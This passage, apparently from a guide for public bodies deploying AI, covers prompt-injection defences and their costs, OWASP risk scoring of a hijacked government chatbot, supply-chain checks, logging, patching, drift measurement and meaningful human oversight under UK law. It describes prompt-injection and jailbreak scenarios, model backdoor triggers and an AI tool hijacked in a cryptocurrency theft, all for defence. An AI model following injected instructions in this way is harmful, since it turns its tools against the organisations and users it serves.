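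Defences can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Against a fixed set of attacks, the filter cut the attack success rate from below 10 per cent to zero, but the model's success rate on ordinary tasks, with no attack under way, fell from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. When the testers tailored new attacks to the filter, 8.2 per cent succeeded. A supplier who reports a zero on a fixed test has therefore given little evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

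*AutoDojo* also found that attacks worked better when users left more for the model to decide. In its banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time for the most open-ended requests and 13.9 per cent for fully specified ones. This gives deployers another reason to define narrow tasks.

Since a deployer cannot rule out deception, it has to limit what a deceived system can do. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that an outsider can trick into using its powers on their behalf. The worst case is the damage that the outsider could do with direct access to the same tools. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should therefore drop to those of that person. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to delete the organisation's records, because the stranger would not be allowed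 to. Ordinary code has to enforce this limit, because a deceived model may ignore a rule in its instructions.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this approach. One model plans the actions from the user's request alone, and ordinary code then controls where untrusted data may go. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with filters and other defences on 40 newly generated test cases. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 45 to 5 per cent, but the share of tasks that the model completed under attack fell from 70 to 32.5 per cent. With PromptArmor, a rival defence, the model completed 75 per cent of tasks and 12.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. The two defences differ by only three successful attacks out of 40, which is weak evidence that CaMeL is more secure. The drop in task completion with CaMeL is much clearer, and a deployer should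 measure it on its own tasks before choosing a defence.

In the Playbook, the UK Government similarly says that a generative model's output should never lead to a destructive or irreversible action, such as sending an email or changing a record, without a person reviewing it first. This rule is hard to apply to agents, since they are meant to act without constant approval. David C suggests that a language model may not be a good choice for uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

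### A threat scenario in numbers

The Playbook contains five threat scenarios and rates each one for likelihood and impact, using a method from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. An assessor scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9 and averages them. An average below 3 is LOW, from 3 to below 6 is MEDIUM, and 6 or more is HIGH. The assessor scores impact the same way, but averages the four technical factors and the four business factors separately. OWASP prefers the business average when the assessor has good information about business impact. The assessor then uses a grid to combine likelihood and impact into an overall severity.

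In one scenario, a chatbot on a government website answers questions about a public service, and a malicious user writes a prompt that gets round its instructions. The UK Government rates the likelihood HIGH. It rates the impact LOW if one user receives an odd reply, and HIGH if the reply causes real harm, for example by sending someone who wants to pay a bill to a fraudulent site. It published only these bands, so the assessor has to choose the numbers. The scores below are one plausible choice from OWASP's options.

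| Likelihood factor | Open chatbot | With an injection filter | With filter, sign-in and log review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 3 (some technical skills) | 3 | 3 |
| Motive | 4 (possible reward) | 4 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 9 (no access needed) | 9 | 7 (some access needed) |
| Size of group | 9 (anonymous internet users) | 9 | 6 (authenticated users) |
| Ease of discovery | 7 (easy) | 7 | 7 |
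| Ease of exploit | 5 (easy) | 3 (difficult) | 3 |
| Awareness | 9 (public knowledge) | 9 | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | 8 (logs without review) | 8 | 3 (logs with review) |
| **Average** | **6.75, HIGH** | **6.5, HIGH** | **5.25, MEDIUM** |

For the fraudulent payment site, reasonable business scores are 3 for financial damage, 9 for reputation, 7 for non-compliance and 3 for privacy. These average 5.5, or MEDIUM. But the UK Government also counts user harm and misinformation, and OWASP lets assessors add factors. Scoring these two at 9 and 7 raises the average to 6.33, which matches the HIGH rating in the Playbook. A silly but harmless reply might score 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1 on the same six factors, which averages 1, or LOW.

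Suppose the department redesigns the chatbot so that it can only choose from answers staff have already written. An attacker can still deceive the model, but the worst result is that a user gets the wrong official answer. The impact scores are then 1, 1, 2, 0, 3 and 3, which average 1.67.

| Design | Likelihood | Impact | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot that writes its own replies | 6.75, HIGH | 6.33, HIGH | Critical |
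| Same, with a filter | 6.5, HIGH | 6.33, HIGH | Critical |
| Same, with filter, sign-in and log review | 5.25, MEDIUM | 6.33, HIGH | High |
| Open chatbot limited to approved answers | 6.75, HIGH | 1.67, LOW | Medium |

The filter alone does not change the severity. Restricting what the chatbot can say lowers the severity by two levels because it removes the harmful outcome, even though attacks remain just as likely. However, the restricted chatbot cannot answer unexpected questions.

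The method has weaknesses. Its likelihood score rises with the attackers' skill, so an attack anyone could carry out in plain English scores lower on that factor than one that needs an expert. OWASP acknowledges that people have long debated the skill scale, and it points readers to more mature methods, including one from the US standards agency NIST.

The Playbook's ratings also need checking before anyone copies them. In another scenario, a hacker emails an official an attachment that makes an AI search tool leak private data. The UK Government rates the likelihood of this as LOW. If the attackers are anonymous internet users (9) expecting a high reward (9), the average stays below 3, the cutoff for LOW, only when all six other factors get their lowest possible scores, including "theoretical" for ease of exploit. But according to the same scenario, similar techniques have already worked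 against commercial models. The rating probably came from general judgement, which OWASP permits, but a department that calculated the score itself would most likely get a higher rating.

### Checking suppliers, models and data

Few deployers build everything themselves, so much of their risk comes from other people's models, data and software. In March 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US released joint guidance on this risk, revising an earlier Australian text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists advice on quarantining outside data and testing model performance among the additions.

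The full guidance, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) also published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials from suppliers, listing what went into a system. For a model, it should include the sources of the training data and the known limitations. If researchers later discover that a public dataset was poisoned, a deployer with these lists can find out which of its systems used it. The Code also recommends that Developers record the source of training data and the date they obtained it. Bills of materials for AI are still developing, however, and a supplier may not have one.

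A cryptographic hash shows only whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. The publisher runs the model file through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. The deployer runs its copy through the same function. If even one character of the file has changed, the strings will almost certainly differ. Under the Code, Developers "shall" release hashes for model components they make available to others, and System Operators "shall" have ways to authenticate their assets.

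A matching hash shows only that the deployer has the file the publisher released. It does not reveal changes made before publication, as NCSC-NZ notes for data, so a model that its developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data will pass. A hash also offers little protection if an attacker controls the website and can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature helps in that case because the attacker would also need the publisher's secret key.

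Some formats for saving models can carry code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. The joint guidance recommends formats that store only the model's numerical weights and cannot run code, and says they rarely have significant downsides. It cites research from 2025 in which infected model files passed the security checks of popular sharing platforms. Scanners can catch some malicious code, but the UK Government notes that the scanning tools on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, cannot determine whether a model's training data was poisoned.

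The agencies advise organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have checked it, and to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. Contracts can restrict the supplier's use of the deployer's data for training, grant audit rights and set out each party's responsibilities. The Code allows a deployer to use a poorly documented model, but the deployer must be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance because no other supplier exists. The deployer must also assess the risk, apply controls and share the documentation with users.

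### Testing and the decision to launch

Deployers must do their own testing even when suppliers provide test scores. Provision 7.3 requires System Operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and provision 9.2 requires them to test the whole system before deployment, with the Developer's support. DSIT blurs this slightly in the introduction to Principle 10, which says that organisations "should also consider" testing before deployment. It is safer to follow the numbered provisions, which use "shall".

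Tests should compare the system's outputs with known good answers and look for bias. NCSC-NZ warns that the comparison is worthless if someone has also tampered with the reference data, so the deployer has to protect that data as carefully as the model. Even a thorough test can miss a hidden trigger, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. One partial remedy is to give the same task to several models trained on different data and investigate any that disagree with the rest. This costs more, and the agencies accept that it may be impractical for low-risk uses.

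Security testing needs people who adapt their attacks to the defences, because fixed tests poorly predicted the results in *AutoDojo*. The Code recommends independent testers with relevant skills but does not require them. A deployer can therefore adhere to the Code while relying on its own developers, who may overlook the same problems in testing that were overlooked in the design.

No provision requires anyone to record the decision to launch, but US memorandum M-25-21 requires a signature from the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact use. In its Playbook, the UK Government asks for documented review and escalation processes, an AI review board or programme board, and an inventory of AI systems with their purposes, owners, risks and key dates. A deployer can combine these into a short launch record that gives the approved version and its hash, the test results, the permissions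 granted, the remaining risks and the name of the person who accepted them. The incident and recovery plans required by provision 6.5 should also be ready and tested by launch.

The approval can cover only part of the service. The NCSC's earlier checklist for agents, from May 2026, advises organisations to start small and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A department could approve a chatbot for 200 signed-in users and one topic, then require a new decision before opening it to the public. That decision should start with a new threat model, because anonymous users would change several of the likelihood scores.

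## How is a system kept secure while it runs?

An approval to launch covers one version of a system, with particular permissions, in a particular environment. All of these can change within weeks, as staff adjust settings, suppliers replace models and attackers find new flaws. The deployer therefore has to control access, record activity, install patches, watch performance and inform users for as long as the system runs. DSIT covers most of these duties in Principles 10 to 12 of the Code of Practice. The NSA and its partners give more technical detail in their 2024 guidance on deployment.

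### Hardening the environment and controlling access

An AI model runs on ordinary servers, so an intruder can often reach it without any technique specific to AI. The NSA therefore starts with standard security measures, such as running the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off container or virtual machine that limits what an intruder could reach from inside it. Firewalls should use allow lists, which permit named connections and block everything else. If a parking chatbot only fetches data from the permit database, its list of outgoing connections needs one entry, and a hijacked chatbot cannot send residents' details to an attacker's website. The deployer also has to patch the specialised chips that run the model. The same person should be accountable for the security of the AI system and of the whole organisation, so that a data science team's project goes through the usual checks.

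The NSA wants deployers to separate users from administrators and to require phishing-resistant login and dedicated workstations for administrators. It also prefers attribute-based access control to role-based access control. A role-based system gives every caseworker the same access, while an attribute-based system can also check the device, the time of day and whether the case belongs to that caseworker. DSIT requires System Operators to evaluate their access controls and identify "appropriate measures" for models, data and interfaces, but leaves the choice of measures to them.

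A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need separate protection. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its safeguards and search it for weaknesses for as long as they like. The NSA recommends encrypting the weights, isolating their storage, and keeping the decryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys. It also recommends two-person control, so that no single administrator can copy or alter the weights.

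An attacker can also learn about a model just by querying it, and may be able to reconstruct some of the training data by sending thousands of slightly different inputs and comparing the answers. The NSA advises returning only the data that the task requires and watching for rapid or repetitive inputs. For example, a fraud model that returns "review" or "no review" reveals less than one that returns a score to four decimal places.

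Which of these protections a deployer needs depends on how it deploys the model. A deployer that uses a supplier's API never holds the weights, but it has to protect its access keys and any data it connects. If a deployer runs an unmodified model that anyone can download, it has no reason to keep the weights secret. It still has to guard against tampering, because an intruder who changes the weights changes how the model behaves. It can do this by scanning for changes and comparing the running copy's hash with one stored elsewhere.

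### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after hijacking one of its internal AI tools along the way. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a news report on the company's initial findings of 3 November, describes four stages:

- **June:** A developer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which store and trade the currency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the device and changed the credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.
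- **September:** A second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a fictitious company.
- **20 October:** The attacker used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
- **29 October:** The attacker launched the theft from one of those developers' computers, using credentials stolen from the other.

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers this the only new element. He argues that the other steps didn't need a model and relied on familiar weaknesses such as reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

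It remains unclear what the AI tool was, what it could access and how the attacker took control of it. The attacker may have used prompt injection, or may have swapped the software, since Greig reports that the September break-in allowed the hackers to replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. The theft is therefore weak evidence about any particular AI vulnerability, but better evidence that a deployer should treat an internal assistant as a privileged system, even if only staff can use it. If an assistant can run commands on colleagues' machines, anyone who controls one employee's laptop may be able to do the same. A deployer can reduce this risk by giving the assistant short-lived credentials and requiring a fresh login before it connects to another person's machine.

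Binance's security software did not detect the malware on the engineer's computer. This supports the NSA's advice to assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened, and to design the network so that compromising one device does not give an attacker access to the rest.

### What to log, and for how long

Greig reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) that the Binance attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, which made the investigation harder. Logs are of little use if an intruder can delete them. The NSA recommends immutable backups, meaning copies that nobody can change, especially for log data.

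DSIT requires System Operators to log the actions of users and of the system, but only recommends analysing the logs. An organisation can therefore follow the Code even if nobody reads its logs until something goes wrong. The NSA asks for logging of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts. In an agent, the intermediate states would include the documents it retrieved and the tools it called.

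Full-text logs are most useful after a prompt injection. Suppose an assistant deletes a folder because a supplier's email contained hidden instructions. In a log of actions alone, the deletion looks like normal use by an authorised account. An investigator also needs the email's text to explain what happened.

Stored text also creates a risk, because people type medical details, passwords and confidential drafts into AI systems, and a log collects them in one place. A more detailed log is more useful to investigators, but also to anyone who steals it.

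| Record | What it can establish | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time, account and model version | Who used which version, and when | Patterns of use by individuals |
| Tool calls and permission checks | What the system did | The layout of internal systems |
| Full prompts, retrieved documents and replies | Why the system did it | Personal data, passwords and confidential files |

One compromise is to keep the first two kinds of record for a year or more and the full text for perhaps 30 days, with an alert that stops the deletion when something looks wrong. The Binance theft gives a rough test. The theft came nine days after the attacker used the AI tool, so 30 days of full text would have covered both, but not June, when the campaign began. The longer-lasting records would still have covered June, though without the full text.

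Removing personal data before storage also helps, but it removes some evidence. For example, if an attacker plants a false bank account number in an invoice, a filter that strips out account numbers will delete the most useful clue.

Immutable logs can conflict with data protection law, which bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A deployer can give each record an expiry date, or encrypt each day's logs with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable, including backups. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. DSIT requires System Operators to tell users how the system stores their data and whether employees or partners review that data.

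### Patching and the outages of November 2026

Under Principle 11, Developers "shall" provide security updates where possible and notify System Operators, who "shall" pass the updates on to users. DSIT recognises that some AI flaws have no patch and requires Developers to have contingency plans for them. It does not set a deadline for installing updates, and a deployer can make a mistake by installing one too late or too soon.

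A run of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 illustrates the danger of updates themselves. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that each organisation gave:

- Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed partly because of a server upgrade. The company traced the problem to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer.
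- Apple attributed disruption to its App Store and other services to an internal update.
- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments.
- A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the US for more than four hours.
- An internal network that the NSA uses for classified information went offline.

Only the NSA outage has a reported link to urgent patching. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the authorities had called for rapid updates. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after the patching some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" because of it. The agency said only that the network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance". The Trump administration found no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers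 had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. There is therefore good evidence that updates can break systems, but only Clayton's account of the NSA outage supports blaming haste.

Delays in installing security patches have also become more dangerous. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Once a supplier releases a patch, every organisation that has not installed it is easier to attack.

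A staged rollout reduces both risks. The deployer installs the patch on a test copy, then on a few live machines, restarts them, and continues only if they work. This can take hours instead of weeks, and the restart would reveal the kind of failure Clayton described. It would probably not have caught Microsoft's defect, which did no visible damage for months. A deployer therefore also needs to be able to undo an older change, using the rollback measures it prepared before launch.

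### Why a model update differs from a software patch

An ordinary patch usually changes a few lines of code, so engineers can read the changes, work out which functions they affect and concentrate their tests there. A model update may change billions of weights at once, and nobody can predict from comparing the weights which answers will differ. The new model may write better summaries but misread a form that the old one handled correctly. The deployer's instructions and filters may also work less well, because staff adjusted them to the old model's behavior.

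For this reason, DSIT's Code recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing and evaluation, though it does not define "major". The NSA similarly advises deployers to run a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security whenever the model version changes, before putting the system back into service. The Code also requires System Operators to re-run evaluations for a new version, so their duty to test an update is stronger than the Developer's, which is only a recommendation.

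An update can raise a system's average score and still make it worse for some users. Suppose a department tests two versions of a chatbot on the same 1,000 questions. The old version answers 920 correctly and the new one 930. Comparing the answers question by question shows that the new version corrected 50 mistakes and introduced 40 new ones. If 30 of the new mistakes are about disability payments, the update has made the service worse for disabled people. The overall gain of ten correct answers could also be due to chance, so it would be a poor reason to accept the harm.

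The team should also repeat its attack tests, because models differ widely in their resistance to prompt injection. Even a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, can alter every answer while the weights stay the same. A sensible rule is to run a short set of tests after any change to prompts, filters or settings, and the full set after any change to the weights.

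### When the supplier changes a hosted model

A deployer that hosts its own model decides when to update it, but with a hosted service the supplier decides, so the model may change even when the deployer's own software does not. The NSA wrote its guidance for self-hosted systems, so it is of limited use for hosted services.

The first protection is to pin the version. Suppliers often give each release a fixed name and also offer a general name that always points to the latest release. An application that requests the fixed name keeps the same model until the supplier withdraws it. The deployer can then choose when to move. A tax authority, for example, could avoid changing models in its busiest week. Pinning is often impossible for AI features embedded in office software, because the vendor updates all customers at once.

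The deployer should test the new version before moving to it. DSIT recommends that Developers support this with beta testing and versioned APIs, which let customers call a particular release. The deployer can start with its own evaluation set and then run the new model in "shadow" mode, where it receives copies of real requests but users see only the old model's answers. The team must first disable any tools that could send messages or change records, or the shadow model will act on each request a second time. If the results are good, the deployer can move a small share of users to the new version before the rest.

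Pinning a model version only delays a model change, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models. The contract should give the deployer enough notice to prepare for the replacement. If a full evaluation takes six weeks, 30 days' notice is too short. For an important service, the deployer can also keep a tested alternative from a second supplier.

Under provision 7.4 of the Code, System Operators must tell users before updating a model. Developers must notify System Operators of security updates, but the Code does not require them to give notice of other model changes. The supplier may also change a system prompt or filter without changing the model's name. DSIT recommends that Developers keep a log of such changes and says they "may" share it. A deployer that wants to know about these changes should require notice in the contract, and should re-run a small set of tests every week even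 when the supplier has announced nothing.

### Measuring drift

A system can get worse even if nobody changes the model. It may receive unfamiliar inputs, such as letters about a new benefit. The right answer to a familiar input may also change. For example, if the government moves housing appeals from one office to another, the letters look the same as before, but the model now sends them to the wrong office.

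Accuracy is the most direct measure of how well a running system performs, if the deployer can find out which answers were right. When a model routes letters, staff will forward any that reach them by mistake, so the share of forwarded letters is a good indicator. With a fraud model, the deployer may learn which answers were right only after months of investigation, and often only for the cases that the model flagged. Deployers therefore also compare the current pattern of inputs or outputs with an earlier one, which they can do without knowing the correct answers.

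A common statistic for this is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check credit-scoring models. The analyst divides cases into groups and compares each group's share in a baseline period with its share now:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is group i's expected (baseline) share, aᵢ is its actual share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means summing over all groups. Both factors are positive when a group's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. The PSI is zero if nothing has changed.

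Suppose the letter-sorting model placed letters in three categories, with these shares at launch and six months later:

| Category | Launch (e) | Now (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Tax | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| Benefits | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.115** |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher indicates a major shift. The result of 0.115 is just high enough to investigate, and the table shows that benefits letters account for most of it. The team could check a sample of those letters by hand.

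These thresholds are only conventions, and small samples can cross them by chance. If nothing has changed, the expected PSI is roughly (B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M), where B is the number of groups and N and M are the two sample sizes. That is about 0.002 with three groups and 2,000 letters in each period, but about 0.18 with ten groups and 100 letters, which would trigger an unnecessary investigation. A team that always compares this month with last month can also miss a slow change that would be obvious against the figures from launch.

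The PSI also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. If the model spread the new benefit's letters across the three categories in the old proportions, the index would be zero even if hundreds of letters were misrouted. It would miss the housing appeals for the same reason. It also cannot distinguish an innocent change from an attack, although DSIT and the NSA both want deployers to watch for drift partly because it may be a sign of an attack.

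Free text is harder to measure because it has no natural groups. A team can group a chatbot's replies by length, topic or whether the chatbot refused to answer, and calculate a PSI for each. But if the chatbot began quoting last year's permit price to everyone, these PSIs would not change, because "the permit costs £40" and "the permit costs £60" have the same length and topic.

Two other checks fill some of this gap. In the first, the team asks the system a set of questions with known answers every week, and updates the set whenever prices or rules change. This detects changes in the model, but only on the questions the team thought to include. In the second, staff review a random sample of real conversations. If one reply in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 replies has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. A deployer that deletes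 all text immediately has to review conversations live or skip this check.

### What to tell users

Besides explaining how the system handles their data, System Operators must give users guidance on appropriate use, including the system's limitations and the ways it may fail. They must also tell users about security-relevant updates in accessible language. A useful notice might say that the assistant will use a new model from Monday and that staff should check any figures it gives for housing costs, since users told only of "improvements" would have no reason to check.

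Describing a security flaw before it is fixed could help attackers. The deployer can announce the date and practical effect of the fix in advance and withhold the technical details until the patch is in place.

DSIT directs these notices only at End-users. A caseworker who uses an AI tool to assess claims should be told about a new model, but the Code does not require anyone to tell the claimants. It recommends only that people in the claimants' position receive support during and after a cyber security incident.

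## What counts as meaningful human control, and at which stages is it needed?

In its shorter version of Playbook Principle 4, the UK Government asks for human control throughout a system's lifecycle. Like the full version, it requires people to validate high-risk decisions but does not list them. Elsewhere, the Playbook says that the right amount of human involvement depends on factors such as the complexity of the output, its potential impact and the specialist knowledge it requires. A department should therefore plan more review for a tool that recommends refusing visas than for one that sorts its post. If the risks are too high even with a reviewer, the department must reconsider whether to use AI at all.

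For chatbots, the Playbook replaces live review with testing, regular checks and user reports. Testing and checks catch mistakes only in answers to the questions staff try and in the conversations they read. A user's report can lead a reviewer straight to a mistake, but only if the user recognises it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a carer that carers cannot claim a benefit, the carer may simply not apply, without reporting the mistake.

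The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) advises teams to weigh a chatbot's benefits against the harm from wrong answers. It suggests giving users easy access to human staff, and accepts that sometimes the right choice is not to use the system. Control at other stages may be enough for a service that gives information, but it is poorly suited to one that decides whether somebody gets paid, because nobody would see the decision before it took effect.

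### Five conditions for meaningful control

A person who clicks "accept" on 300 recommendations a day without opening a file has no meaningful control over those decisions, even though they approve each one. A deployer can test for meaningful control by checking five conditions: information, competence, time, authority to overrule, and freedom from pressure to agree. No official text sets out exactly this list, but each condition has at least some basis in UK data protection guidance and the EU's AI Act.

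The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published the current draft of its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and will use it to inform a statutory code of practice. The criteria for human involvement are in one chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), and may still change. On 13 November, the ICO still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising.

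Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. Article 14's measures include a way to stop the system. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, the Act's preamble also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The duties in Article 14 start on the same dates as the deployer's duties in Article 26.

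| Condition | Basis in official texts | A check that a deployer can run |
|---|---|---|
| Information | ICO: the reviewer considers the data and factors behind the decision. Article 14: overseers can interpret the output correctly | Can the reviewer open the original evidence as easily as the recommendation? |
| Competence | ICO: the reviewer has the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Article 14: overseers understand what the system can and cannot do | Can the reviewer describe the kinds of case that the system often gets wrong? |
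| Time | ICO: the review happens while the reviewer can still change the outcome. Article 26: overseers have the necessary support | Do working hours divided by cases allow for a full review? |
| Authority | ICO: the reviewer has discretion to alter the decision. Article 14: overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Can the reviewer overrule the system without a manager's permission? |
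| Freedom from pressure | ICO: involvement is active and not a token gesture. Article 14: overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | Does disagreeing take more work than agreeing, or count against a target? |

Reviewers' need for time and freedom from pressure has the weakest support in the ICO's criteria and Article 14. The ICO's criteria cover when the review takes place but not how long it should last, and neither text sets a maximum caseload. Article 14 covers a person's own tendency to trust the machine, but it does not mention a manager who wants the backlog cleared or a form that requires a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees. A deployer can fix the form by requiring a reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

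For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The Act does not set a number of reviewers for other systems. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, even in good conditions.

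### UK law on automated decisions

The Playbook is out of date on automated decisions. It describes Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, which used to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they had legal or similarly significant effects. The article made exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

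Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it told organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, if both Houses approve.

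Until they do, the ICO's draft is the most detailed official interpretation. Under it, a person should apply the criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its decisions. A manager's involvement is meaningful if, for example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and the manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

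An organisation may now take most significant decisions without human involvement if it provides the four safeguards in Article 22C. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards.

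A stricter rule remains for sensitive information such as health data. An organisation may base a solely automated significant decision on it only with explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This matters for disability benefits, where most claims contain medical details.

The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber shows how much the timing of human review matters under the EU GDPR. In August 2026 it fined the company €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed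 the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. Under the new UK articles, a company could in principle suspend a driver automatically and offer the review afterwards. It would still have to inform the driver properly, which the Dutch authority found Uber had failed to do.

Government guidance is stricter than the new UK law. In its ethics framework, updated seven weeks before the law changed, the government tells public bodies to avoid fully automated decisions that could significantly affect people, and to have a person make the final decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns that the duty to explain automated decisions clearly may also be a barrier to using the law's new freedom widely.

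An organisation with token reviewers may believe that Article 22C does not apply because a person approves each decision, and so offer none of the safeguards. If the approval is not meaningful, the decision is solely automated and the organisation has broken the law. This is a realistic danger, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

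If the human involvement is real, the person affected loses the Article 22C safeguards but can still rely on general public law. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation without finding out whether the council could carry out its alternative plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed for the decision. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues from this ruling that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case.

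The argument is persuasive, but the duty is hard to enforce. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, so an authority that made a few superficial inquiries might still win. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights, while Huq thinks the existing test can adapt.

### Principle 4 of the Code of Practice

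Data protection law covers decisions about people. In DSIT's Code of Practice, oversight is a security measure, and only one of the five provisions under Principle 4 is a requirement.

| Provision | Who acts | What they do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Developers and/or System Operators | Design in, and maintain, the capability for human oversight | Should |
| 4.2 | Developers | Make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, for instance through explainable models | Should |
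| 4.3 | Developers and/or System Operators | Where human oversight is a risk control, design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to support it | Shall |
| 4.4 | Developers | Verify that the system contains the security controls that the Data Custodian specified | Should |
| 4.5 | Developers and System Operators | Make End-users aware of prohibited uses | Should |

A deployer can follow the Code without any human oversight. But if it writes in its risk assessment that "a caseworker will check every alert", it is relying on oversight as a control, so provision 4.3 applies and it needs evidence that the check works. A screen that shows the reason for each alert would be a technical measure, and a trial with deliberately wrong alerts would be one way to verify it.

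Provision 4.3 covers only technical measures, so an organisation could meet it with an excellent review screen and still give its staff only 30 seconds per case. The words "and/or" also leave open whether the Developer or the System Operator has to act, which the contract should settle. Since the Code is limited to cyber security, it is doubtful whether 4.3 covers a review whose only purpose is to prevent unfair decisions, but a public body would be wise to verify such a review anyway.

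### Ranking benefit claims for investigation

Suppose a department receives 10,000 benefit claims a month, of which 500 contain an error that an investigation would find. Its ten investigators can examine 500 claims. A model ranks all the claims by risk and sends the investigators the top 500. Of these, 150 contain an error and 350 are correct.

| Stage | Who has control | What they control |
|---|---|---|
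| Design | Senior responsible owner (the official accountable for the project), Data Custodian and Developer | The purpose of the ranking, the data it uses and the type of model |
| Testing | Test team, with investigators taking part | Whether the model and the human review work well enough |
| Launch | Senior responsible owner | Whether to accept the remaining risks, and who oversees the live system |
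| Each decision | Investigator | Whether the claim is wrong and whether the payment changes |
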